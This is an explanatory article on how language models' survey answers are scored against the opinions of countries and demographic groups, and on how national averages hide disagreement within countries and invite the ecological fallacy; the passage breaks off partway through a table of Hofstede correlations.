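# Aggregating opinion data by country or demographic group, and the disagreement it hides

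## How is a language model compared with the opinions of a country or group?

People often ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, questions that have no correct answer, such as whether abortion should be legal or whether employers should prefer citizens to immigrants when jobs are scarce. Researchers who want to know whose opinions a model's answers resemble mostly use methods from public opinion research. They give the model a multiple-choice question from an existing survey, look up how the people of some country or demographic group answered it, and calculate how close the two sets of answers are. The average over many questions is an alignment score. This score measures only resemblance, so a model can score high for a group and still be unsafe or wrong.

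To compare a language model with a country, researchers need a single summary of the country's opinions, even though its people disagree. They usually use the percentage of survey respondents who chose each answer.

### From interviews to percentages

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked people in about twenty countries how often military force can be justified against a country that may seriously threaten their own but has not attacked it. They could answer often, sometimes, rarely or never. Turkey's answers are a convenient example.

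Such answers are collected in interviews. In the 2025 round, according to Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025), interviewers in Turkey spoke face to face with 1,048 adults at random addresses in 105 blocks of households. Each interview produces one record, which contains all of that person's answers and details such as age, education and region. A file that keeps these records separate is called respondent-level data. A researcher can use it to work out, for example, how many women under 30 answered "never", or whether the people who answered "never" also have a poor opinion of the United States.

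A sample rarely matches the population exactly, so the pollster gives each record a survey weight, higher for kinds of people the sample has too few of and lower for kinds it has too many of. In India, Pew interviewed extra people in majority-Muslim subdistricts and then weighted all 3,545 interviews to match the national population. Weighting keeps every answer in the file but reduces precision somewhat. The Turkish survey has a design effect of 2.10, so its 1,048 interviews are about as informative as 500 from a simple random sample, and its margin of error is 4.4 percentage points. Weighting may barely change the percentages. In June 2025, when Pew also began weighting its US surveys on past presidential vote, 182 of 184 estimates shifted by a point or less, according to Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote*.

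Information is lost at the next step, when the researcher adds up the weights of the respondents who chose each answer and keeps only the totals. On the military-force question, 29% of the Turks who gave an answer chose "often", 20% "sometimes", 12% "rarely" and 39% "never". Those four shares are the group distribution. They show that Turkish opinion is concentrated at the two ends, which a single average would hide. But without the individual records, no one can find out who the 29% are or what they think about anything else.

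### From a model to percentages

To compare a language model with a population, researchers need a distribution of answers from the model, which they can get in several ways. One is to read the model's token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If the prompt lists the answers as A, B, C and D and stops where a letter should follow, the probabilities of those four letters, rescaled to sum to one, serve as the model's answer distribution. Another way is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's output, and count the answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) used this method, called repeated sampling. A newer method is to ask the model directly what percentage of people would choose each option.

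These methods can give different distributions for the same model. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a benchmark by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which models came closest to the human percentages when they stated percentages directly. In the same benchmark, models that could describe a group's opinions well often failed to reproduce them when answering one question at a time. An alignment score therefore depends on the method of questioning as well as the model.

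### GlobalOpinionQA and the scoring of countries

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied this procedure to whole countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, with 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, an academic study of beliefs and values in more than 60 countries. The samples are of ordinary polling size. The World Values Survey aimed for 1,200 effective interviews in most countries, 1,000 in those with fewer than two million people, and 1,500 in large and diverse ones such as China and Brazil.

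For each question *q*, country *c* and answer option *o*, Durmus and colleagues define the country's share as

P(*o*) = (respondents in *c* who chose *o*) ÷ (respondents in *c* who answered *q*).

They then took the model's probabilities for the same options. Their prompt gave the question, the options and the beginning of a reply that the model had only to complete with a letter. For each question they computed the similarity between the two distributions, then averaged these similarities over the questions to get the model's score for that country.

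The similarity is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. To find this distance between two distributions P and Q, first take their midpoint M, the average of the two shares for each option. Then measure how far each of them diverges from M, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖M), which is the sum over the options of *p* × log(*p*/*m*). The distance is the square root of the average of the two divergences:

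JS distance = √( ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M) ).

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Suppose a model assigns all its probability to "yes" and a country splits evenly between "yes" and "no". The midpoint of the two distributions is (0.75, 0.25), and their divergences from it are 0.415 and 0.208. The distance is the square root of the average divergence, √0.311 = 0.56, and the similarity is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. The scientific software library SciPy uses natural logarithms by default, which give a distance of 0.46 for the same pair.

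On the Turkish question, a model might put 10% on "often" and 30% on each of the other three answers. Its Jensen-Shannon distance from the Turkish shares would be 0.27 in base 2, so its score on this question would be 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. The model's score for Turkey is the mean of its scores on the individual questions.

Durmus and colleagues scored one model, which Anthropic had trained with human feedback and a set of written principles. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries. The main conclusions largely held when the researchers shuffled the order of the options. On some questions, the model put nearly all its probability on one answer while people in every country were divided.

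### What the released file keeps

Most later users of GlobalOpinionQA download it as a table. Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023) lists four columns: the question, the answer options, the source survey, and "selections", which gives the percentage of respondents in each country who chose each option. There is no column for individual respondents, sample sizes or subgroups. The formula above divides one count by another, and the file includes only the resulting percentage. A user can learn that 39% of Turks answered "never", but not how many people that was, how they differed from the 29% at the other end of the scale, or whether the two groups also disagreed on the next question.

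Some of this detail seems to have been lost before the dataset was put together. The Turkish shares on military force are exactly 27, 19, 11 and 37 divided by 94. On another question, about Germany's influence in the European Union, the Italian shares are 62, 3, 35 and 1 divided by 101. These numerators look like whole-number percentages from published tables, which need not add up to 100, rather than counts from a thousand or so interviews. If so, the shares probably do include Pew's survey weights, although the formula counts every respondent equally. The rounding is harmless because it changes a share by only about half a point, while the margin of error is several points.

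Some entries in the file are labelled "non-national sample", including several for China, so a country's figures do not always represent its whole population. Pew also did not ask every question in every country, so two countries' scores can rest on different sets of questions. The question on Sweden's Moderate Party, for example, has answers only from Sweden. At least one row combines several questions that begin with the same words. Its listed question is which of two statements about military force and terrorism comes closer to the respondent's view. The Chinese figures are answers to that question, but the Australian figures are shares of people choosing between statements about the coronavirus and about compromise with other countries. The distance between China and Australia on this row would be close to the maximum but meaningless. Without respondent-level data, a user cannot trace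 and repair such an error and can only drop the row.

Durmus and colleagues concede in a footnote that averaging "elides the fact that there is significant variability in opinions within a country", but defend it as an assumption that the comparison requires. They also write in their limitations that it is unclear what to do when people within a country disagree. Some simplification is necessary, but where individual records exist, a researcher can avoid this one by scoring a model against each respondent and then averaging the scores. The footnote gives no figure for the variability, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the assumption is a mild one.

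### OpinionQA and demographic groups

A few months earlier, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison for groups within one country. Its dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 questions from 15 surveys that Pew conducted between 2017 and 2021 with its American Trends Panel, a standing panel of US adults. Between 2,500 and 10,200 people answered each survey. The researchers used their individual answers, weights and demographic details to compute a distribution of answers for the whole US public and one for each of 60 groups, such as Democrats, people over 65 or people with an income below $30,000.

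OpinionQA starts from respondent-level data, so anyone with the Pew files can regroup the respondents. Its scores still depend on one distribution of answers per group and question, and each group is defined by a single trait. A 70-year-old widowed Catholic woman in Texas counts towards the distributions for women, over-65s, the widowed, Catholics and Southerners, and each distribution combines her answers with those of other respondents who have that trait.

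Santurkar and colleagues chose a different distance, because most survey answers have an order. Suppose that all the respondents say "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends in "not at all". One model answers "a fair amount" and another "not at all". The Jensen-Shannon distance is 1 in both cases, since neither model shares any answer with the people, yet the first model is plainly closer. The Wasserstein distance captures this. It numbers the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it is the average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second. Dividing by the largest possible distance, which is one less than the number of answers N, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and the alignment score is

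the average over questions of 1 − (Wasserstein distance) ÷ (N − 1).

The first model scores 0.67 and the second 0. Refusals can't be placed on such a scale, so Santurkar and colleagues left them out and separately compared how often models and people refused.

On the Turkish question, the imaginary model from before is 0.37 steps away from the public, so its score is 1 − 0.37/3 = 0.88. The same answers scored 0.73 under the Jensen-Shannon distance. Both scores are correct, but scores from different studies can be compared only if the studies used the same distance.

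It is also not obvious what counts as a high score, so Santurkar and colleagues scored groups of people against one another for comparison. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the US public as a whole than any of the nine models they tested, and most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. A single model's scores often differed only modestly between groups. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for example, scored 0.661 against very conservative Americans and 0.721 against liberals. Santurkar and colleagues asked readers to use the scores to examine model behaviour, not as a target to optimise.

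### Country scores in 2025 and 2026

Since then, models have changed much more than the way human opinions are summarized for the comparison. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 on 144 World Values Survey questions in 66 countries and regions. They asked each model to state percentages, because token probabilities can be badly calibrated and some companies do not release them. Like Durmus and colleagues, they represented human opinion in each country by the share of people answering a question who chose each option. They used the Wasserstein score from OpinionQA.

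GPT-5 had the highest average score across the countries, at 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. Asking the question in a country's own language usually raised the score. When told to answer as a German, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.888 for Germany in English and 0.905 in German. Liu and colleagues also compared the models with three waves of the survey, using 75 questions that appear in all three, and found the models closest to the most recent opinions.

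One part of their analysis averages twice, first pooling people into countries and then countries into a world. Since no model can match every country at once, they propose this average human distribution as the ideal and test whether a model's opinions are closer to a given country's than the average is. By this test, DeepSeek-R1 under-aligns with Chile despite its high score, because average human opinion is even closer to Chile's.

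Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, scored GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions from the same survey. They compared the models with groups of people interviewed in a given language in a given country, using the survey weights. GPT-5.4 came closer to the human answers when they asked it to predict how a person from the country would reply (an average distance of 0.270) than when they asked it to answer as such a person (0.313). Their total of 21,008 responses works out to exactly one per model, prompt wording, group and question, so each score compares a single answer with a whole distribution of human answers. Where people disagree, no single answer can have a distance of zero. On the Turkish question, the closest possible answer, "rarely", would still be 0.39 away.

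Four studies are too few to show how common the practice is, but Czolgowski and Iyasele, who reviewed the field in September 2026, write that most existing work evaluates models at the level of countries or populations and overlooks the subgroups inside them. In response, they split three countries into 63 combinations of sex, age and education. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) treats each group's answer shares in the World Values Survey as the ground truth for judging models that developers have adapted to particular groups. It counts any respondent from Germany as "German" and anyone who chose 1, 2 or 3 on a ten-point scale from left to right as "liberal".

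## How much do people inside one country disagree?

Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that opinions vary within a country but didn't measure how much. Psychologists who compare cultures have estimated this variation for decades, because they too usually represent a country by its average. In most of their estimates, about 70% to 99% of the variation in people's answers is within countries, and the rest is between them. The share depends on the topic, the countries in the data, and whether the researcher compares individuals or averages.

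### Splitting the variation in two

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual measure of how much answers differ. Its square root is the standard deviation. When people belong to groups, the total variance is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between them. Suppose three people in country A answer 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and three people in country B answer 4, 7 and 10. The mean of all six answers is 6 and their variance is 7. Within each country, the answers have a variance of 6 around that country's mean. The two country means, 5 and 7, have a variance of 1 around the overall mean, which added to the 6 within countries gives the total of 7.

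The intraclass correlation is the between-group part as a share of the total:

intraclass correlation = between-group variance ÷ (between-group variance + within-group variance).

In the small example it is 1/7, or 14%. It gets its name because it also equals the correlation between the answers of two people picked at random from the same group. In real samples, country means differ partly by chance, so researchers estimate the two parts with methods that allow for this, such as a random-effects model.

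In a larger example, closer to real surveys, people answer on a scale from 1 to 10. The means of many countries have a standard deviation of 1, and the answers within each country have a standard deviation of 2.5. The intraclass correlation is 1² ÷ (1² + 2.5²) = 1 ÷ 7.25, again about 14%. If answers follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, two people from the same country differ by 2.8 points on average, and two people from different countries by 3.0. When two countries' means are a full point apart, a random person from the higher country scores above a random person from the lower one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the means were equal.

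The gap between countries can be large even when it accounts for only 14% of the variance in answers. On a yes/no question, two countries of equal size reach that share when 69% of people say yes in one and 31% in the other. A gap of 60% to 40%, which most newspapers would report as a clear national difference, gives a share of only 4%. These shares are small because each country has a large minority who answer like the majority in the other.

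GlobalOpinionQA gives the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer, which is enough to calculate this split for any one question. If the four answers on military force are numbered 1 to 4, the Turkish answers have a variance of 1.60. The largest possible variance on that scale is 2.25, which occurs when half the people choose 1 and half choose 4.

### Estimates from surveys of values

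Many of the available estimates use the framework of Geert Hofstede, whose 1980 book *Culture's Consequences* compared employees in the information technology industry across countries. It scored each country on four dimensions: power distance (how far people accept inequality of power), individualism, masculinity (how far people put achievement and competition before care and quality of life) and uncertainty avoidance (how nervous unclear situations make people). Hofstede reported that nationality accounted for only 4.2% of the variance in individual answers, but later researchers often used the national scores as if they described each person from the country. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), a critique of this tradition, cites a recalculation of Hofstede's data that gives roughly 2 to 4%, and a review of other research that gives 1.2% for individualism.

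Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) found a higher share in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*. They collected 558 studies that measured Hofstede's dimensions with the original questionnaire or a compatible one, put the scores on a common scale, and grouped the samples into 32 countries and regions. Country accounted for about 16 to 21% of the variance, depending on the dimension, and the other 79 to 84% was within countries. They concluded that national averages are poor estimates of the values of individuals or small groups.

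Each data point behind this 80% is the average of a whole sample, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so the figure doesn't estimate how much individuals disagree. In the ten-point example above, if every data point were the mean of 100 randomly chosen people, 94% of the variance would lie between countries. Taras and colleagues found a far smaller share, so samples from the same country must have differed for other reasons, such as the year, the questionnaire or the kinds of people in them (one might consist of students and another of managers). This is good evidence that different groups within a country can have quite different averages. It doesn't measure how much members of the same group disagree, and Taras and colleagues call for a study with individual-level data from many countries.

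*Differences in work values* (2014) had such data for Hofstede's dimensions. Its random-effects models estimated that about 85% of the variation was within countries, close to the 86% in the ten-point example.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, asked the same question about more general values, such as security, tradition and achievement. They used three sets of data, each with its own way of measuring values:

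| Survey | Respondents | Countries | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | representative samples | 19, all European | 42,359 |
| World Values Survey | representative samples | 62 | 84,887 |

Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement about which values matter most, even across countries, and took this to refute strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity values had the pattern expected if each country had its own shared culture. They also ruled out two artefacts, response style (such as a national habit of choosing high ratings) and the reference-group effect, in which people rate themselves against their compatriots, so that real differences between countries disappear from the answers.

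Their finding also shows why a low intraclass correlation needs careful reading. The correlation measures the between-country share of the total variance, which can be low because compatriots disagree a great deal or because countries are nearly alike. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found that countries rank values in much the same order. In representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, the most important values were benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people), and the least important were power, tradition and stimulation. The pattern was similar among schoolteachers in 56 nations and college students in 54, and the rankings in 83% of the samples correlated at least 0.80 with the worldwide ranking.

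Suppose the standard deviation on some value is 0.5 inside countries and 0.2 between country means. The intraclass correlation is 0.04 ÷ 0.29, the same 14% as before, although almost everyone gives nearly the same answer. To measure how much people disagree, a researcher needs the within-country standard deviation as well as the intraclass correlation.

### The share depends on the topic

The surveys that researchers use to score language models cover more than values. In *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) calculated intraclass correlations for 243 variables in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, a source of GlobalOpinionQA. Their main analysis covers 87,882 people in 59 countries. Twenty judges sorted the questions into topics, and the researchers averaged the correlations within each topic.

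The right-hand column below converts each average into the chance that a random person from one country outscores a random person from another, when the two countries' means differ by one standard deviation of country means. The conversion assumes normal distributions, as in the ten-point example.

| Topic | Share of variation between countries | Chance that the person from the higher country scores higher |
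|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 68% |
| Religion | 26% | 66% |
| Migration | 17% | 63% |
| Corruption | 17% | 63% |
| Economy | 13% | 61% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 59% |

Questions about which qualities children should learn also had an average share below 10%, and people nearly everywhere said that family was important. No share exceeded 50%, even on the topics where countries differed most. Religion also stands out in Fischer and Schwartz's study, where Palikot and colleagues report that differences between countries accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how devout people said they were.

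The shares also depend on which countries are included. When Palikot and colleagues added the European Values Study, which brought the total to 88 countries and gave Western ones more weight, the new shares correlated only 0.60 with the old. An intraclass correlation from one survey may therefore not hold for a survey of different countries.

A country's alignment score averages over all these topics. A question about sexuality, where nationality predicts answers fairly well, counts as much as a question about science, where it predicts them much less well. Two datasets with different mixes of topics could therefore make countries look more or less distinct, even if the same people answered both.

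### The argument from the cultural map

Some researchers reject the conclusion that nations are poor units for studying values. In *Changing Mass Priorities*, Ronald Inglehart, who directed the World Values Survey, and Welzel (2010) write that differences between countries "dwarf the differences within given societies". Their evidence is a map that places 53 societies by their average position on two dimensions. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, national pride and obedience, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from an emphasis on economic security and conformity to one on self-expression, tolerance and trust. An oval on the map marks the average standard deviation inside a country, and it covers a tiny fraction of the area over which the countries are spread.

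The averages on this map are very stable. Across successive waves of the survey, countries' scores on the two dimensions correlated 0.92 and 0.95, about as highly as measures of national income or democracy do. Separate surveys also produce similar results. Across 22 societies, the share of people who never or practically never attend religious services correlated 0.97 between the 1999 values surveys and the 2002 European Social Survey, and differed by an average of 3.5 percentage points. Neither result would be possible if opinion surveys mostly recorded random answers.

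Inglehart and Welzel also find that nationality explains far more of the variation in these values than education, occupation, income, sex or region. On the map, the average American graduate is closer to less-educated Americans than to European graduates, and Chinese graduates are far from Japanese ones. The two researchers say a national mean for an attitude is like income per person, which economists use routinely although it leaves out the differences between rich and poor.

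Part of the conflict with the other studies comes from the choice of questions. The two dimensions are the ones that accounted for over half of the variation between countries across many questions, so they cover subjects on which countries differ unusually strongly, notably religion. The share of people who call God very important in their lives ranges from 3% to 98%. If two equally large countries were at these extremes, 90% of the variation in their combined answers would be between the countries. Inglehart and Welzel do not extend their claim to opinions in general, and write that most attitudes are too transient to serve as stable attributes of a society.

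The map also suggests more agreement within countries than its own numbers imply. If people's positions follow a normal distribution, an oval that extends one standard deviation in every direction contains only about 39% of a country's people. Inglehart and Welzel report that most nationalities are at least one or two standard deviations from the Italians, and they describe the overlap as surprisingly small. At a distance of one standard deviation, two normal distributions overlap by 62%, and a randomly chosen person from the higher country outscores one from the lower country 76% of the time. At two standard deviations, the overlap is 32% and the chance is 92%. These differences are much larger than in the ten-point example, but at one standard deviation about one comparison in four still goes against the national averages.

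People in the same country can disagree even if nationality predicts their values better than education does. Nationality can be the best single predictor of a person's values and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, tested the claim of small overlap on different questions. They used European Social Survey answers from 61,299 people in 33 countries. The survey describes 21 imaginary people with different priorities and asks respondents how similar they are to each one. To remove differences in how people use the scale, they subtracted each respondent's average rating from each of that person's answers. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method, to sort people into types by their whole pattern of answers, without using their nationality.

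Respondents fell into six types, and every country had all six, in different proportions. The largest type, with 38% of respondents, had only mild preferences among the values. In earlier work, Magun and Rudnev had found that the averages of European countries differed by much less than twice the standard deviation within countries. The claim that countries overlap little is therefore wrong for these values in Europe. It may still hold for Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions worldwide, where country averages are further apart.

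### Averages of towns and regions

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, also defend the nation as a unit of analysis. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so differences between individuals are the wrong evidence for or against national culture. In their view, averaging cancels the random and arbitrary variation in individual answers, leaving the culture's central tendency. They call this the "miracle of aggregation". When they averaged World Values Survey answers by town and by region, nations accounted for most of the variation among those averages, and towns and regions of the same country clustered together. Ethnicity, language and religion explained very little beyond nationality.

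Such a result would appear even if the individual differences were all genuine. In the ten-point example, nationality accounts for 14% of the variance between people. If we divide each country's respondents at random into towns of 25 people, roughly the average number per town or village in the data that Palikot and colleagues used, the variance between town averages within a country is only 6.25 ÷ 25 = 0.25, and the share between countries rises to 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%. With 111 people in each unit, the average number per region in the same data, it reaches 95%. The share rises even though nobody's opinion has changed, because averaging cancels sincere disagreement between neighbours as well as mistakes in filling in the form.

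The finding by Akaliyski and colleagues about towns still counts against the view that countries are made up of distinct local cultures. If towns in the same country had strongly different cultures, their averages would remain far apart however many people each town contained, and the towns would not cluster by nation. The finding is compatible with wide disagreement among the residents of every town.

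Taras and colleagues also analysed averages, but found that only about a fifth of the variance was between countries. The difference in data probably explains much of this contrast. The World Values Survey puts the same questions to samples meant to represent each population, while the 558 studies that Taras and colleagues analysed used several questionnaires over several decades, often with students or employees. They also found that certain characteristics group samples better than country does. Some of these, such as economic freedom and corruption, are measured for whole countries, so sorting by them separates countries and periods but not people from the same country interviewed at the same time.

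### How much of the disagreement is measurement error?

The argument about noise should be tested separately, because survey answers do contain errors. People misread a question, choose between two neighbouring answers almost at random, or would answer differently the next day. *Differences in work values* points out in a note that such errors add the same amount to the variation within countries as to the total variation, which makes the within-country share too large.

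If half of the within-country variance in the ten-point example is error, the real variance within countries is 3.125 instead of 6.25, and differences between countries account for 1 ÷ 4.125, or 24%, of all real variance. When one country's mean is one point higher than another's, the chance that a random person from the first country scores higher than a random person from the second rises from 61% to 66%. Error would have to make up 84% of the within-country variance for differences between countries to account for half of all real variance.

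Random error could plausibly account for half of the variation in scores on short scales. In the European Social Survey, the ten scales that researchers build from the 21 descriptions have reliabilities between about 0.4 and 0.7, where 1 means no random error. Alignment scores are based on single questions, which may well be noisier than scales that combine several. Random error can therefore explain a good part of the apparent disagreement inside countries, but under these assumptions about three quarters of the genuine variation is still within countries.

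Other errors have the opposite effect and can make countries look more different than they are. If a translation makes one answer sound milder in one language, or if people in one country avoid the ends of a scale, everyone interviewed there shares the error, so averaging over more respondents does not remove it.

### Does disagreement mean that there is no national culture?

Shalom Schwartz, who developed the theory of values behind several of these surveys, accepts that values vary much more within countries than between them. In *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture in Light of Empirical Findings* (2014), Schwartz concludes that culture exists outside the individual, as the expectations and pressures that people meet in schools, workplaces, laws and other institutions, rather than as values in their minds. People in the same country respond to these pressures differently,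 so they can share a culture and hold different values. The average of their values is an indirect sign of that culture.

On this definition, a low intraclass correlation is no evidence against national culture, but people within the country still disagree just as much. When researchers compare a language model with survey answers, they compare it with what people said in interviews, and a high score cannot show that most people in the country hold the opinion in question. The national average may be a reasonable indicator of a country's institutions, but the spread of answers is just as relevant for describing its people.

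In *Sociodemographic Differences Within Countries Produce Variable Cultural Values*, Greenfield (2013) replies to Schwartz that people do share values, but with others in similar circumstances rather than with all their compatriots. Greenfield argues that education, wealth and city life shape values, and that people in every country differ in all three. Greenfield also predicts that the share of variation in values found within countries has grown, because economic inequality inside countries has increased while countries have become more alike in schooling, technology and urban living.

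The evidence for this historical trend is weak. Greenfield notes that Hofstede established the nation as the unit of shared values in 1980, and that Fischer and Schwartz published their contrary finding in 2011. But Hofstede's own figure for the between-country share, 4.2%, dates from 1980, so a small share is not a recent discovery. The two studies also used different questions and different kinds of respondents, and showing a trend would require asking the same questions at several dates. Palikot and colleagues cite research finding that rich Western countries and the rest of the world moved further apart on values of tolerance and self-expression, the opposite of what Greenfield expects.

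Beugelsdijk, Kostova and Roth (2017), in *An overview of Hofstede-inspired country-level culture research in international business since 2006*, also give a practical reason to keep countries as units. International business means crossing national borders, so researchers in that field need to know what changes at a border. Beugelsdijk and his colleagues accept that equating country with culture is too simple, and recommend studying how much people agree within each country alongside the average.

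In their own illustration, they plotted the standard deviation of people's values in each country against how "tight" its culture is, meaning how strong its social norms are and how little deviation people tolerate. The correlation was −0.58, so people in tighter cultures tended to have more similar values. Within Europe, Magun and colleagues also found that the six types were more evenly mixed in Nordic and Western European countries than in post-communist and Mediterranean ones. A single worldwide figure such as 85% therefore hides differences among countries, and a national average reflects people's views more closely in some countries than in others.

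## What can group figures not tell us about individuals?

The more answers vary within a country, the less we can infer about any one person from its average. Researchers can also go wrong when they use a correlation between country averages to draw conclusions about individuals. For example, they might find that a model's alignment score is lower in more religious countries and conclude that the model agrees less with religious people. This conclusion can be wrong even if every average is exact. Statisticians call this mistaken inference from group figures to individuals the ecological fallacy.

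### Robinson's census figures

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gives the classic demonstration, using the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten or over, 16% of Black Americans and 3% of white Americans were illiterate, as were 10% of people born abroad and 3% of people born in the United States. Robinson calculated how strongly being Black and being born abroad each correlated with illiteracy, first among individuals and then among the percentages for states and for the Census Bureau's nine regions.

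| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | 48 states | 9 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

For race, the regional correlation is almost five times the individual one. For foreign birth, even the sign changes. Immigrants were more often illiterate than other Americans, but states with many immigrants had fewer illiterate people, because immigrants had mostly settled where the native-born population was more literate. (Later researchers found an error in the state data and corrected −0.526 to −0.46, which doesn't affect the argument.)

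A correlation between regions uses only each region's totals, expressed as percentages. In New England, 76,000 of 6.7 million people were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. Those totals would be the same whether every Black New Englander could read or none could. A correlation between individuals also depends on how many people were both Black and illiterate, which in New England was about 4,000.

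Robinson also derived a formula that connects the correlations. In the simple case where the same share *s* of the variation in both traits lies between groups, it can be rearranged as

individual correlation = *s* × group correlation + (1 − *s*) × correlation within groups.

The share *s* is in effect the intraclass correlation from the previous section. If it is 14% for both traits, the correlation among all individuals is 14% of the correlation across countries plus 86% of the correlation within them. Two traits that correlate at 0.9 across countries and −0.2 within them would then correlate at about −0.05 among all individuals.

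The formula also explains why Robinson's correlations were stronger for regions than for states. When small areas merge into larger ones, less of the variation lies between areas, and the group correlation usually moves further from the individual one. A correlation across countries therefore depends partly on the size of the units.

### Averages, correlations and the reverse error

Writers use the term "ecological fallacy" for several mistakes. Brewer and Venaik (2014), in *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, distinguish the error about correlations from a simpler one they call the averaging fallacy, which is assuming that a member of a group has the group's average characteristics. The average Turkish answer on military force lies between "sometimes" and "rarely", but only 32% of respondents chose either. Wedgwood and colleagues warn users of their benchmark that even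 an accurate forecast for a country should not be used to stereotype people from it.

Even researchers who accept that individuals differ can make the mistake Robinson described, which is to assume that a relationship between two traits across groups also holds across individuals. Kuppens and Pollet (2014), in *Mind the level*, found examples in a study by Oishi and Diener that compared nations. Life satisfaction was lower in more religious nations (a correlation of −0.50), but reviews of studies of individuals find that more religious people are more satisfied. People in poorer nations reported more meaning in life, but when Kuppens and Pollet added each person's own income to the analysis, people with higher incomes reported slightly more meaning.

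The opposite error, inferring group patterns from individual ones, is called the atomistic or individualistic fallacy. Someone who knew only that richer people find more meaning in life might wrongly predict that richer nations do too. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes a related belief among health researchers, that associations among individuals are always closer to the truth than associations among groups. An article from Harvard Medical School attributes some of this belief to overinterpreting Robinson, who argued only that group data cannot stand in for individual data.

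Group data are the right data for questions about groups. A national law or school system affects nearly everyone in a country, so researchers learn little about its effect by comparing residents with one another. Smith and Bond (2019) report in *Cultures and Persons* that countries' individualism scores predict other national statistics fairly well, with an average effect size of 0.46 in one review, but do not predict how individuals behave.

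### An example with alignment scores

Suppose a researcher scores a model against every respondent in three equally large countries, then averages the scores by country.

| Country | Religious share | Score, religious people | Score, other people | Country mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| B | 50% | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| C | 80% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

In all three countries, the model agrees with religious people more than with others, by 0.10. Across the countries, however, the mean score falls by 0.12 each time the religious share rises by 30 points, a correlation of −1. Someone who saw only the religious shares and the country means would naturally report the opposite, that the model is biased against religious people.

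The means fall because religious and nonreligious people in C both agree with the model 0.30 less than their counterparts in A. The reason might be the country's politics, its income, or a poor translation of the questions. Whatever the reason, retraining the model to agree more with religious people would widen the gap inside each country without addressing the cause of the low score in C.

The reverse error, inferring group differences from individual ones, gives an equally bad prediction. The 0.10 advantage of religious people implies that C, where the share of religious people is 60 percentage points higher than in A, would score 0.06 higher than A, but it scores 0.24 lower.

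Researchers can still draw the wrong conclusion from individual data if they ignore country. Across all respondents, the religious ones average 0.59 and the others 0.61, so the model again seems to agree slightly less with religious people. This is because most religious respondents live in B and C, where scores are low for everybody. To see the pattern within countries, researchers have to compare people with others in the same country.

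Real differences between countries may be large enough to cause such reversals. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) analysed how closely several models aligned with respondents to the European Social Survey. Alignment scores were lowest for Bulgaria and highest for Sweden, a gap of 0.09. No single social or demographic trait produced a gap as large.

The example also assumes that a country's score is the mean of its people's scores. Durmus and colleagues' scores are not averages over people, so it is even harder to draw conclusions about individuals from them.

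### Do national value dimensions describe people?

Some studies, including *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), compare language models with national cultures using Hofstede's dimensions, such as power distance and uncertainty avoidance. To find these dimensions, Hofstede averaged the answers to each question within each country, then looked for questions whose averages rose and fell together. These averages can be correlated across countries even when individual people's answers to the same questions are not.

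Brewer and Venaik reproduce Hofstede's correlations for two of the dimensions. The individual-level correlations are medians from five occupational groups, and the country-level correlations cover 53 countries.

| Pair of questions | Individuals | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Power distance** | | |
| Employees not afraid / manager seen as autocratic or persuasive | −0.05 | −0.44 |
| Employees not afraid / prefers a consultative manager | 0.03 | 0.53 |
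| Manager seen as autocratic or persuasive / prefers a consultative manager | 0.07 | −0.53 |
| **Uncertainty avoidance** | | |
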